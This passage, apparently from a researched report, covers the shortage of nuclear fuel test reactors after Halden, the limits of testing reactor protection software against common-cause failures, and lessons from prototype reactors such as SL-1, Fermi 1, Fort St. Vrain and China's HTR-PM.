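The NEA estimated that the world would need one or two in-reactor loss-of-coolant tests, two to four reactivity tests and five to ten power ramps a year. It thought copying Halden would be very difficult and suggested dividing the work among several reactors. Its meetings led to FIDES, a programme in which member countries share the cost of experiments at different sites (OECD NEA, 2022). IFE also agreed to work with the Belgian centre that runs the BR2 reactor.

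The programme has produced results, though slowly. The American Nuclear Society's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025) reported the first completed test in a FIDES series on high-burnup fuel in reactivity accidents, seven years after Halden closed. Power ramp tests were the hardest to replace. BR2 could run them only between its normal operating cycles, with the other experiments removed. Another candidate, MIR, was in Russia, whose NEA membership was suspended in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. A third, France's Jules Horowitz reactor, was then still five or six years from ready and is now expected to start in 2032.

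### The Versatile Test Reactor

Halden mainly served light-water reactors. For fast reactors, the Department of Energy planned the Versatile Test Reactor (VTR), a sodium-cooled reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat and no electricity. The department's *Record of Decision for the Final Versatile Test Reactor Environmental Impact Statement* (2022) specified a flux of at least 4 × 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre per second. Six fixed positions would hold experiments monitored by instruments in real time, and one of these could let operators insert and remove samples while the reactor was running. Other samples could replace ordinary fuel or reflector assemblies.

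A 2018 law required DOE to build a fast test reactor, by the end of 2025 if practicable. Supporters noted that TerraPower had run some of its tests in Russia's BOR-60 because the United States had no fast test reactor. In *Idaho project tests the limits of DOE aid to advanced reactors* (Physics Today, 2021), the physicist Jeff Terry said that studies taking ten years in the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) would take three in the proposed Versatile Test Reactor (VTR). That saving is smaller than the roughly tenfold difference in flux implies, perhaps because preparing, cooling and examining samples takes the same time in either case.

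The Versatile Test Reactor (VTR) was estimated to cost $2.6–5.8 billion. In *It's time to cancel the Versatile Test Reactor*, published in The Hill, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that taxpayers would be paying the same companies for two nearly identical reactors, the VTR and Natrium. DOE might not decide whether to build the VTR until late 2027, so it would probably not be available until the mid-2030s. Lyman proposed adapting Natrium to serve as a test reactor too, and noted that GE Hitachi had once offered a dual-purpose reactor. The VTR's director, Kemal Pasamehmetoglu, replied that combining the two would serve neither purpose well.

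Congress also wanted companies or foreign governments to contribute. Pasamehmetoglu thought this would not work for a facility open to competing firms, and asked whether taking one company's money would shut out its rivals. Senate appropriators had asked for a public–private partnership plan by January 2021. DOE confirmed only in 2023 that no such plan existed, according to *DOE Belatedly Admits it Stiffed Congress on Plan for Versatile Test Reactor* (2023) by the campaign group SRS Watch.

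DOE requested $145 million for the Versatile Test Reactor for the 2022 budget year, and Congress provided nothing. *Fissile material programs in the US budgets for 2022 and 2023* (von Hippel, 2022) attributed this to the overlap with Natrium and a lack of private interest. DOE still formally decided to build the reactor in July 2022, but Congress did not restore the funding. There was no sign of a revival by late 2026, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Versatile Test Reactor* page describes the project in the past tense.

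The critics were right that the VTR would come too late for the first new fast reactors. But Natrium, their alternative, is not yet available either. It was due in 2028 and received its construction permit only in March 2026. It also cannot supply the evidence for its own first fuel, because TerraPower needs that evidence to get an operating licence. It could test later fuels if its owner were willing to interrupt electricity production.

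### What remains and what is coming

| Facility | Main use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ATR, Idaho | Long irradiation, mostly with slowed neutrons | Running since 1967 |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR), Tennessee | Irradiation of small samples | Running since 1965 |
| TREAT, Idaho | Short bursts of power | Restarted in 2017 |
| DOME, Idaho | Complete reactors up to 20 megawatts of heat | Open since April 2026 |
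| LOTUS, Idaho | Complete reactors up to 0.5 megawatts of heat | In development |
| Jules Horowitz, France | Irradiation and power ramps | Under construction, due in 2032 |
| PALLAS, Netherlands | Medical isotopes and some irradiation | Under construction, planned for about 2030 |
| MBIR, Russia | Irradiation with fast neutrons | Under construction, planned for the late 2020s |

ATR carries the largest share of American fuel testing, but the Navy regularly uses more than half of the reactor's capacity. The Navy wants 200 operating days a year, more than the reactor has been providing. DOE considered replacing or upgrading ATR at a cost of $4.9–19.8 billion, then suspended the project and chose to maintain the existing reactor until at least the early 2050s, for about $1.26 billion over 20 years. A more immediate problem is used fuel, because GAO warned that ATR may have to stop after 2030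 without more space to store it. Rearranging the storage building would cost about $4 million, but senior DOE officials had not finished evaluating the plan more than a year after they received it.

An old test facility can return to service. DOE put TREAT on standby in 1994 and restarted it 23 years later, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE resumes transient reactor test operations after 23 years*. TREAT can run reactivity tests, but its bursts are far too short to replace a long irradiation.

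DOME and LOTUS are buildings where developers can install and run their own small reactors. DOME reuses EBR-II's containment structure, and the American Nuclear Society reported in April 2026 that Idaho National Laboratory had declared it "open for business". LOTUS is for reactors that need tighter security. NRIC, the DOE centre responsible for both, had approval to order the LOTUS parts with the longest delivery times (NRIC, 2025). Developers can use these facilities to test how a whole reactor behaves, but these tests do not replace long irradiations.

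Oklo is developing a private fast test reactor called Pluto, fuelled with plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International described a series of criticality experiments in Nevada as the project's first public technical milestone.

Facilities without nuclear fuel close too. NuScale has shut its one-third-height test loop in Oregon, though a university there uses a modified version for teaching and research, according to NuScale's *Research & Development* page. Closing a loop saves money, but the company may have to rebuild equipment if a design change or a reviewer's question requires another test.

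### Ways to need fewer tests

One response to the shortage is accelerated fuel qualification. Developers traditionally irradiate full-size fuel, examine it, adjust the design and repeat. In the accelerated approach, they start with a computer model of the fuel, use it to identify the properties that matter most, and measure those in small, quick experiments. They use full-size irradiation mainly as a final check. This can eliminate whole rounds of testing, but only if the model includes the process that makes the fuel fail. Existing models of TRISO fuel missed the main cause of failure in AGR-1 and AGR-2.

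Small samples reach high burnup sooner because they are easier to cool. In a cylindrical pellet of radius R and thermal conductivity k, producing heat at a rate q per unit volume, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = qR²/4k.

If the radius is halved, the pellet can produce heat four times as fast for the same ΔT. Burnup then accumulates four times as fast, so a four-year test takes one year.

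Accelerated tests on small samples don't speed up every process by the same factor. Diffusion distance grows with the square root of time, so in a quarter of the time fission products travel only half as far. The temperature gradient doubles because the same temperature difference spans half the distance. If developers get the extra power from more highly enriched fuel, the cladding receives only a quarter of the neutron dose. Small samples are therefore good for measuring swelling or conductivity at a given burnup, but they provide much weaker evidence about how fuel and cladding degrade each other over years.

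Irradiating fuel samples is a practical first step. Lightbridge, which is developing a metallic fuel for light-water reactors, has had its first batch of samples irradiated in ATR and removed, according to World Nuclear News' *First Lightbridge fuel samples removed from INL's Advanced Test Reactor* (2026). The company will still need evidence about complete rods.

Ion beams can damage metals even faster, doing years' worth of damage in days. But the ions penetrate only a few micrometres and do not reproduce the chemical changes caused by fission.

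Computer models can replace some tests at conditions between those engineers have already measured, and can show which experiment would be most informative. Idaho's proposed VULCAN programme would use AI to find new materials and run automated experiments, and Wagner said it could cut decades of work to years. That is plausible for choosing alloys, analysing results and preparing documents, which take up much of the time. But AI does not speed up irradiation, and a model trained on existing data is least reliable for a new alloy or a higher dose, where an applicant most needs help.

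Federal spending may nevertheless shift towards models. The Department of Energy's request for the 2027 budget year would keep funding for advanced modelling at $28.6 million but cut the programme for nuclear research facilities by 21%, to $36 million.

An applicant can also start with a lower burnup limit, as TerraPower plans to do with Natrium, and seek a higher one after examining some of the used fuel. This approach requires more frequent refuelling in the early years. It also cannot show how the fuel behaves in accidents, so the applicant still needs furnace or transient tests.

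## Digital control systems and failures that testing cannot rule out

Engineers often cannot run enough realistic tests to show that a reactor's protection software is as reliable as the safety case requires, even though they can test it repeatedly on ordinary computers without using one of the few test reactors.

The protection system detects an accident and starts the response. It compares measurements such as pressure, temperature and neutron levels with set limits. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system inserts the control rods and, if necessary, starts emergency cooling and seals the containment. Passive cooling systems usually depend on it too, because their valves need a signal to open.

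A typical plant's system has four channels, each with its own sensors, and acts when any two signal a need for action. It fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is about 4 × 0.001³, or four in a billion.

That calculation works for random hardware faults, such as a broken sensor, but not for programming errors. A programming error is present from the start and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and four copies of the program will then make the same mistake together. If one demand in 10,000 triggers a shared error, the system fails 25,000 times as often as the calculation suggests, and adding a fifth copy does not help. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper from the NRC's staff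 to its commissioners, described shared failures as less of a concern with older analogue equipment, which has no software and combines fewer functions.

### How many tests would be enough

The 3/n rule for clean records also applies to software, with n as the number of demands it handles without failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
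| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 57 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The two stricter rates are real requirements. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives one in 10 million for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B plant and one in a billion for the proposed British version of the EPR, a large European light-water reactor. A hundred computers could complete the 57 years of tests in about seven months, but the result would depend on whether the simulator was realistic and whether the engineers could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

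Testing takes longer for software that has to work continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is only 1.3 years. A reactor protection system falls between these cases. It rarely has to act, but its program reads sensors continually and may store earlier readings, so each test has to reproduce a sequence of changing measurements.

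The tests also have to resemble real demands, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers can't infer from software passing a severe test that it will pass a milder one, as they can with the load on a steel beam. A program might respond correctly at 149 and 151 bar and fail at 150. A new reactor has no record of real demands, so the simulated ones come largely from safety-analysis codes. If the codes misrepresent an accident, the tests will too.

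Any change to the software restarts the count of successful tests. If a program fails on test 25,000 and engineers correct it, the earlier tests were run on a different program, and the correction may have introduced a new error. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault barely improves reliability, and a bad correction could greatly reduce it.

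Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal limit. A protection program can in principle be a few lines long with no operating system, which would make it far easier to check than an air traffic control network. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a program matches its specification, but the proof does not show that the specification is right for the plant.

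### The Knight and Leveson experiment

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs to the same specification and to combine the programs' outputs by voting. If the programs fail independently, the combination should be far more reliable than any one of them.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against another program that had already been through several million tests.

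Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed on two of those inputs. Programmers who had never met had made the same mistakes. For example, four had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

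Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiments had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. Counting identical faults also does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. The small size of the programs is still a fair criticism, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves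 that the result might not extend to other applications.

Diversity still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 700 to 40 in a million, although the rate would have fallen to about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. In NASA's, the rate fell from 6,000 to 200 in a million.

Programs can fail together even if their authors share no habits or textbooks, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. The probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

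E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate if versions fail independently, and the second is the variation in difficulty across inputs. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000. Adding the second version therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10, compared with 1,000 if failures were independent.

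Cost used to discourage N-version programming. Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but those versions do not necessarily fail independently.

### The American diversity policy

The NRC's 1993 policy requires applicants to assume that a shared error disables the digital protection system, then work through every event in the plant's accident analysis with realistic calculations. If the error could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function, or a different function that serves the same purpose. The applicant must explain why the same error is unlikely to affect both. The backup may be ordinary industrial equipment if it is good enough, and the control room also needs independent displays and manual controls. The policy does not require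 applicants to write several versions of their software. It avoids the testing problem because applicants do not have to know how likely the error is.

Industry wanted more flexibility, and the commissioners approved a revision in May 2023. According to *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), an applicant can now omit a diverse backup by showing that other measures adequately prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure contributes little to the plant's risk. The commissioners also let applicants propose an alternative to the independent displays and controls if the design is as safe without them. Their staff had thought it impractical to relax that requirement on the basis of risk.

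Dorman told the commissioners that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore accept a bounding calculation, but not a claim that good design had made such a failure less likely by some calculated amount. For example, if a certain accident happens once in a million reactor-years, the applicant can assume that the software always fails in it. The added risk from that accident is then at most one in a million per reactor-year.

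The NRC's Part 53 departs from the single-failure criterion, the traditional requirement that a safety function survive the failure of any one component, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Part 53 relies more on assessing the risk of the whole plant, which makes estimates of common-cause failure more important even though they are among the least certain.

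A pending NRC proposal, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would require safety-system designers to address common-cause failures but treat the standard's detailed methods as guidance. In November 2026 the agency also proposed removing wording from older guidance that seemed to stop owners from replacing protection systems with digital ones without its prior approval. The agency said that reading had always been mistaken, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft was still open for comment in early December.

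### Sizewell B and the EPR

Under draft guidance from 1991, British regulators did not let applicants claim that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test record.

Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, needed a protection system a thousand times better than that. Its designers paired a computer-based primary system with a secondary system that used hard-wired magnetic logic instead of software. If one system fails once in 10,000 demands, the other once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10 million demands.

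Engineers also tested the primary system dynamically by feeding simulated plant transients into one of its channels and comparing the responses with those of a separate model. Tens of thousands of such tests could support a claimed failure probability of about one in 10,000 for the primary system. The rest of the argument depended on the secondary system and on its independence from the primary, which testing could not prove. Butler and Finelli gave an example of two programs that fail together 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, but so rarely that a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The case for independence at Sizewell B was stronger than for two programs because its systems used different technology.

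In a joint statement in November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators objected that the EPR's computer systems for normal operation and for safety were too closely connected. A fault in the controls could therefore cause an accident and also disable the system meant to stop it. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that used no computers. Littlewood and Strigini were more troubled by the numerical reliability target, which was a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's, although methods for demonstrating such reliability had not improved to match.

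### Backup systems in the AP1000 and NuScale designs

The AP1000 has a computer-based protection system and a separate backup, the diverse actuation system, which has its own sensors and different electronics. The main system shuts down the reactor by opening the circuit breakers that supply power to the control rods. The backup cuts off power at the motor-generator sets upstream of those breakers, so it still works if the breakers stick. It can also start the passive cooling systems. The backup's automatic functions need two signals to agree, which makes false alarms less likely but means that one failed channel can stop it from acting. Westinghouse accepted this because the backup is needed only if the main system has already failed.

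NuScale built the diversity into the protection system itself, using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the designer configures for a particular task. Two of the four measurement channels and one of the two sets of voting circuits use one type of FPGA, and the rest use a different type. If a flaw disables every chip of one type, the other half of the system can still shut down the reactor.

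A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can work without an operating system or a conventional program, which makes its behaviour simpler to analyse. But engineers still write its logic in a specialised language and use software tools to turn it into circuits, so they can make design errors. Using two types of chip protects against a flaw in one type or its tools, but not against a wrong requirement, such as an incorrect pressure limit, that engineers have built into both.

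### Whether diversity makes a plant safer

Shared software errors have reached real safety equipment. In 1994, staff at the Turkey Point plant in Florida discovered a flaw in the digital sequencers that start emergency equipment in the right order. A sequencer could ignore a genuine emergency signal that arrived during certain automatic self-tests, which were meant to make the equipment more reliable. The sequencers at both of the plant's reactors had the same flaw, so a second sequencer of the same design could not be counted on for protection.

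A good reliability record does not rule out a flaw in shared software. American telephone switches had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. But in January 1990, an error in software that many of them shared disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

The case against diversity is that a second system brings its own faults, maintenance and opportunities for human error. It can also act when it should not, and in a plant like the AP1000, opening the depressurisation valves by mistake would cause a loss-of-coolant accident. The money for a second system might do more good if spent on testing or formal proof, though Knight and Leveson complained that hardly any experiments had compared these options. Diversity requirements can also delay the replacement of ageing analogue equipment. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related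 Digital I&C Systems*, by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, describes software common-cause failure as a remaining obstacle to digital upgrades that would greatly benefit existing plants.

Much of this criticism applies to a second complex computer system that does the same job as the first. A small backup that uses different sensors and no software adds less complexity, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. It also does not need to be extremely reliable, because one that works 99 times out of 100 would stop most accidents in which the main system had failed, provided the same fault had not disabled both.

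## Prototype and demonstration reactors

Separate tests of cooling loops, fuel and control systems can't reveal faults that appear only when all the parts work together in one plant that people have to run and repair. A leak in one system can corrode another, and a late change can invalidate an earlier test. In NRC rules, a "prototype" is a plant that matches the standard design in features and size, but engineers also use the word for smaller or earlier versions. A demonstration reactor is usually a first plant meant to show that a design works at a useful scale. Three American reactors that had problems and a recent Chinese test show what such plants can reveal.

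### SL-1

The US Army wanted a small reactor to supply electricity and heat to remote bases. Its prototype in Idaho, SL-1, was a boiling-water reactor that produced 3 megawatts of heat and was meant to be simple enough for a military crew to run. Safety reviewers approved the design in 1958. Argonne National Laboratory started the reactor that August and completed a 500-hour test run by the end of the year. A contractor, Combustion Engineering, then took over.

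The core depended so heavily on its central control rod that lifting that rod alone far enough could start the chain reaction, and no mechanical stop limited how far or how fast someone could lift it by hand. The designers had planned to mix boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the fuel. To get the fuel sooner, they welded thin strips containing boron to the sides of the fuel assemblies instead.

The strips bent and lost boron, which left the core closer to criticality when it was shut down. According to the Department of Energy, engineers inferred the loss from the difference between the control rods' predicted and actual positions. The rods also tended to stick. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* describes a shutdown in which three of the five rods failed to drop fully and motors had to drive them in.

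On 3 January 1961, three men were reassembling the rod drives of the SL-1 reactor after a holiday shutdown when it exploded and killed them. The investigation board's report, *SL-1 Accident* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1961), suggested that the central rod had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it, but the board could not prove this. Witnesses testified that the rod had never given trouble, although records showed that it had failed to drop freely at least once. Idaho National Laboratory says investigators eventually concluded that one of the men had withdrawn the rod by hand.

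The board estimated that the rod had to rise more than about 50 centimetres, adding 1–2% of reactivity at 2–4% per second. Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is above or below a steady state. In uranium-235 fuel, about 0.7% of neutrons are delayed. Once the reactivity exceeds that share, the chain reaction can grow without them. At 3% per second, a core that has just reached criticality passes this point in about a quarter of a second, too quickly for anyone to react.

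No further experiments were needed to recognise the danger. The board found that people at both the contractor and the Commission had known about the deficiencies. After reviewing the loss of boron, engineers had recommended ending the fuel inspections and continuing to run the reactor. Combustion Engineering had apparently not reviewed the reactor's overall safety since February 1959. Nobody was watching the control room instruments when the men moved the rod.

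SL-1's role as a prototype also affected its supervision. Officials opposed adding civilian supervisors to routine night shifts, partly because they wanted to see how a military crew would manage alone. The reactor produced useful evidence about its materials and maintenance, but it was unclear who was responsible for acting on it. According to Idaho National Laboratory, a commissioner said after the accident that in future designs, moving a single rod would not make the reactor critical.

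### Fermi 1

Fermi 1, near Detroit, was meant to show that a sodium-cooled fast reactor could supply a commercial grid. Its designers could draw on some experience from EBR-I, a much smaller government reactor whose core partly melted in 1955.

To prepare for a similar accident, they installed cone-shaped flow guides beneath the core. These directed sodium upwards in normal operation and, in a meltdown, would spread out the falling fuel, making it less likely to restart the chain reaction. A thin zirconium liner protected the guides from the heat, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) dates the liner to 1959, about three years after construction began.

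In June and August 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was abnormally hot, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. They moved some assemblies to investigate and restarted the reactor. On 5 October, at about 30% power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. A piece of zirconium had come loose and blocked the sodium flow into several assemblies, and fuel in two of them had melted.

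Touran puts the blockage at 97%. If an assembly produces 30% of its normal heat but receives only 3% of its normal flow, the sodium's temperature rises ten times as much as normal. The normal rise was more than 100°C, so this would be enough to boil the sodium.

Nobody was injured, but the reactor was out of service for nearly four years and closed permanently in 1972, according to Michigan News Source. Engineers did not replace the liner because they had concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident it guarded against, was impossible.

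A long, full-flow water test of the finished inlet might have shaken the plate loose before anyone loaded fuel. Tests of an earlier version without the plate could not have revealed the problem. The designers could also have made the inlets harder to block, which would have protected the fuel from any loose object.

### Fort St. Vrain

Fort St. Vrain in Colorado was a gas-cooled reactor designed to generate 330 megawatts of electricity, about eight times as much as its predecessor, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its owner made final approval conditional on a nine-month review of Peach Bottom at full power. The designer, General Atomics, also built a facility to test a prototype of the circulators that would push helium through the core, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fort St. Vrain in Pictures*.

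Fort St. Vrain differed from Peach Bottom in design as well as size. Copinger and Moses (2003), in *Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience*, note that Peach Bottom's circulators had electric motors and oil-lubricated bearings. Fort St. Vrain's used steam turbines, with water turbines as a backup, and water-lubricated bearings. Fort St. Vrain also had a concrete reactor vessel instead of a steel one and a different type of fuel element. Peach Bottom therefore provided little evidence about several important parts of the new plant.

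Clean helium was supposed to keep water from the circulator bearings out of the reactor, but water could get in when the helium supply was disturbed. The reactor first went critical in January 1974. A year later, during a restart, its reactivity did not match predictions, and investigators found that water had entered the vessel, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The circulators ran well. The plant's staff told the NRC in 1984 that the trouble came from the circulators' complex control system. *USA*, an item in the Monthly Report to the Nuclear Industry, attributed almost half of the plant's downtime to moisture.

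The original safety analysis had considered large water leaks, but years of small ones caused more trouble. In June 1984, six of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop during an emergency shutdown. Operators drove them in with motors about 20 minutes later. In a November test, several hoppers in the backup shutdown system failed to release their neutron-absorbing material. Moisture had degraded both systems, so two different ways of stopping the reactor were vulnerable to the same cause.

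Another problem began in November 1977, when gas temperatures in the core started to fluctuate. Beck and Pincock (2011), in *High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors Lessons Learned Applicable to the Next Generation*, count 37 episodes over nearly two and a half years, at 30–70% power. The most likely cause was movement of the graphite columns, which were bent by uneven heating and pushed by pressure differences. This movement altered the gaps through which helium could bypass the fuel, and the changed flow then altered the temperatures again. Engineers fitted 84 devices to hold the columns in place, and in November 1981, nearly eight years after its first criticality, the plant ran briefly at full power, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

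The coated-particle fuel performed well. The helium contained less than a hundredth of the radioactivity assumed in one of the main accident analyses. But the plant's poor availability weakened the case for repairing it when workers found cracks in the main steam pipework in August 1989. The owner decided that the repairs were not worth the cost and closed the plant.

Engineers might have found the water problem earlier by testing a circulator with its complete helium and water supplies and deliberately disturbing those supplies. *Fort St. Vrain circulator operating experience* (Brey, 1988) reports that start-up tests revealed some other circulator faults, including damage to the wheels of the backup water turbines. The temperature fluctuations would have been harder to find because they depended on heat, gas flow and loosely stacked graphite acting together. A cold scale model would not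 have bent the columns. Repeated heating and cooling had caused the steam pipe cracks, so only a very long test could have revealed them.

### The HTR-PM cooling tests

China's HTR-PM, in Shandong province, has two gas-cooled reactors that share one turbine. Each is rated at 250 megawatts of heat and uses TRISO fuel in graphite pebbles. The designers claim that the fuel will not overheat even if all active cooling stops. Each core produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor, according to Power Magazine. Decay heat can therefore pass through the graphite and the vessel wall to a passive cooling system outside.

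In August and September 2023, engineers tested passive cooling in China's two HTR-PM reactors, one at a time. Each was producing 200 megawatts when operators cut power to its helium blowers and feedwater pumps, according to the German safety institute GRS. By the usual rule of thumb, the decay heat would have been about 14 megawatts at first, 4 after an hour and 2 after a day. Both reactors cooled down without active cooling. Engineers had previously demonstrated this only in test reactors of up to 45 megawatts, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*.

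Engineers could measure temperatures in the structures around the core, but they cannot attach a fixed sensor to fuel pebbles that move through it, so they have to calculate the peak fuel temperature. This matters because an older German pebble-bed reactor, the AVR, had too few instruments to settle suspicions that some of its fuel had exceeded 1,600°C, as Beck and Pincock report.

The HTR-PM tests are strong evidence that reactors of this size can survive a complete loss of forced cooling from 80% power. Tsinghua University, which developed the HTR-PM, made the broader claim that the result was the first confirmation that commercial-scale "inherently safe" reactors exist. At full power, the decay heat would be 25% greater. The tests took place less than two years after the reactors first started up, so the cores may not yet have reached their long-term mixture of fresh and used fuel.

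The HTR-PM tests did not cover a more severe accident in which a loss of cooling is combined with a broken pipe. In a simple loss of power, the helium stays in the reactor, where its natural circulation helps to spread the heat. If most of the helium escaped through a broken pipe, the hottest fuel would get hotter, and air might enter the core. The performance of the passive cooling system also depends on the weather, and *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* (2025) examines this effect.

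Operators of Japan's HTTR, a test reactor producing 30 megawatts of heat, tested a different combination of failures. In 2022, they stopped both the helium circulators and the cooling system around the vessel, starting from 30% power. In March 2024, they stopped only the circulators, but from full power. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) reported that the chain reaction died down without the shutdown system.

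### Why ordinary parts cause so much trouble

Most of the failures at the three American reactors involved parts that would not have seemed especially novel, such as metal strips, a protective plate, bearings and steam pipes. Japan's Monju, a sodium-cooled fast reactor, had a similar failure in 1995, when a thermometer casing broke in the flowing sodium and caused a leak and a fire. The reactor did not restart until 2010. Brust, Gordon and colleagues compiled sixty years of problems with materials and components in sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors in *Summary of Operational Experience for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*.

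One explanation is that designers concentrate their analysis and tests on the new physics, so the remaining faults tend to be elsewhere. Experience with a familiar part also may not apply in a new setting. Water-lubricated bearings are common in other machines, but at Fort St. Vrain they were next to a reactor that had to stay dry.

Late design changes can make earlier evidence less relevant. The boron strips in SL-1 replaced boron mixed into the fuel, and the zirconium at Fermi 1 was an extra safety measure. Both changes had sensible motives. Engineers tend to review a change for its intended benefit, but they also need to consider what happens if the new part bends, breaks or comes loose.

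Unexpected physics sometimes causes problems. The temperature fluctuations at Fort St. Vrain are the clearest case here, and the AVR may be another. Problems also arise from how a reactor is operated. Copinger and Moses catalogued 279 events that occurred at Fort St. Vrain from 1981 to 1989. They classified 47 as human errors, 22 of which happened during testing.

### Should regulators require a prototype?

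A prototype is good at finding frequent faults. Under the same assumptions as for clean accident records, the chance of seeing a fault that occurs r times a year at least once in T years is

1 − e^(−rT).

Fort St. Vrain had 29 events involving water or moisture detectors in about eight years, or 3.6 a year. At that rate, a prototype would have a 97% chance of revealing the problem in its first year. But a fault that occurs on average once in ten years has only a 26% chance of appearing in three years of operation, and slow damage may not appear at all in a short test.

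Finding frequent faults early could still save a great deal of money. In the 1970s, utilities applied for permits to build large gas-cooled reactors based on Fort St. Vrain's technology, although that plant had not yet proved reliable. The utilities cancelled the projects, but if the reactors had been built, they might have had some of the same problems. *HTGR Plant Availability and Reliability Evaluations* (Cadwallader, Hannaman and colleagues, 1976) put the cost of replacement power for a large plant at several hundred thousand dollars a day. At $300,000 a day, a fault that closed ten plants for a year would have cost about $1.1 billion in dollars of the time.

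A mandatory prototype would require someone to pay for a full-size plant before the vendor could sell the design widely. If the plant took five years to build and three more to reach an equilibrium core and finish its tests, later customers would have to wait at least eight years. Other companies could change their designs or run out of money in the meantime. In 2005, Congress directed the Department of Energy to build a prototype gas-cooled reactor, the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, but the department never built it.

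A prototype's workers and neighbours also have to rely on unproven safety features, and the SL-1 accident showed that even a small reactor on a remote site can be dangerous. Extra protection adds to the cost and may make the prototype less like later plants.

Even a successful prototype may provide little evidence for later designs. Designers often want to make the next plant larger or cheaper, as they did after Peach Bottom. If they change several important features at once, much of the old evidence no longer applies. Beck and Pincock quote an engineer's advice from Fort St. Vrain to "limit technology advances in one single step". Following this advice would make each plant's results more useful for the next design, but would also require more intermediate plants.

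Test results are also of little use to later designers if they are poorly documented. Fort St. Vrain had a research and development licence, which gave its owner more freedom than the owners of other power plants had, partly so that the plant could gather data for later designs. Moses writes that its start-up reports listed calculated and measured nuclear values without explaining how engineers had obtained or reconciled them. As a result, the plant did little to settle questions about the nuclear design of a later gas-cooled reactor. Yankee Rowe, an earlier light-water demonstration plant, had produced extremely detailed reports.

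These drawbacks explain why applicants have preferred tests and analysis. They can choose experiments that address particular uncertainties, run several at once, correct the design before building a plant, and sell the first full-size plant commercially. A smaller reactor can also provide some of the evidence, as EBR-II did.

This approach is usually reasonable for a new light-water reactor, but it is riskier for a design that combines a new coolant, new fuel and new machinery. In practice, the first commercial plant then serves as the prototype, but it may lack the extra protection that the NRC can require for a prototype.

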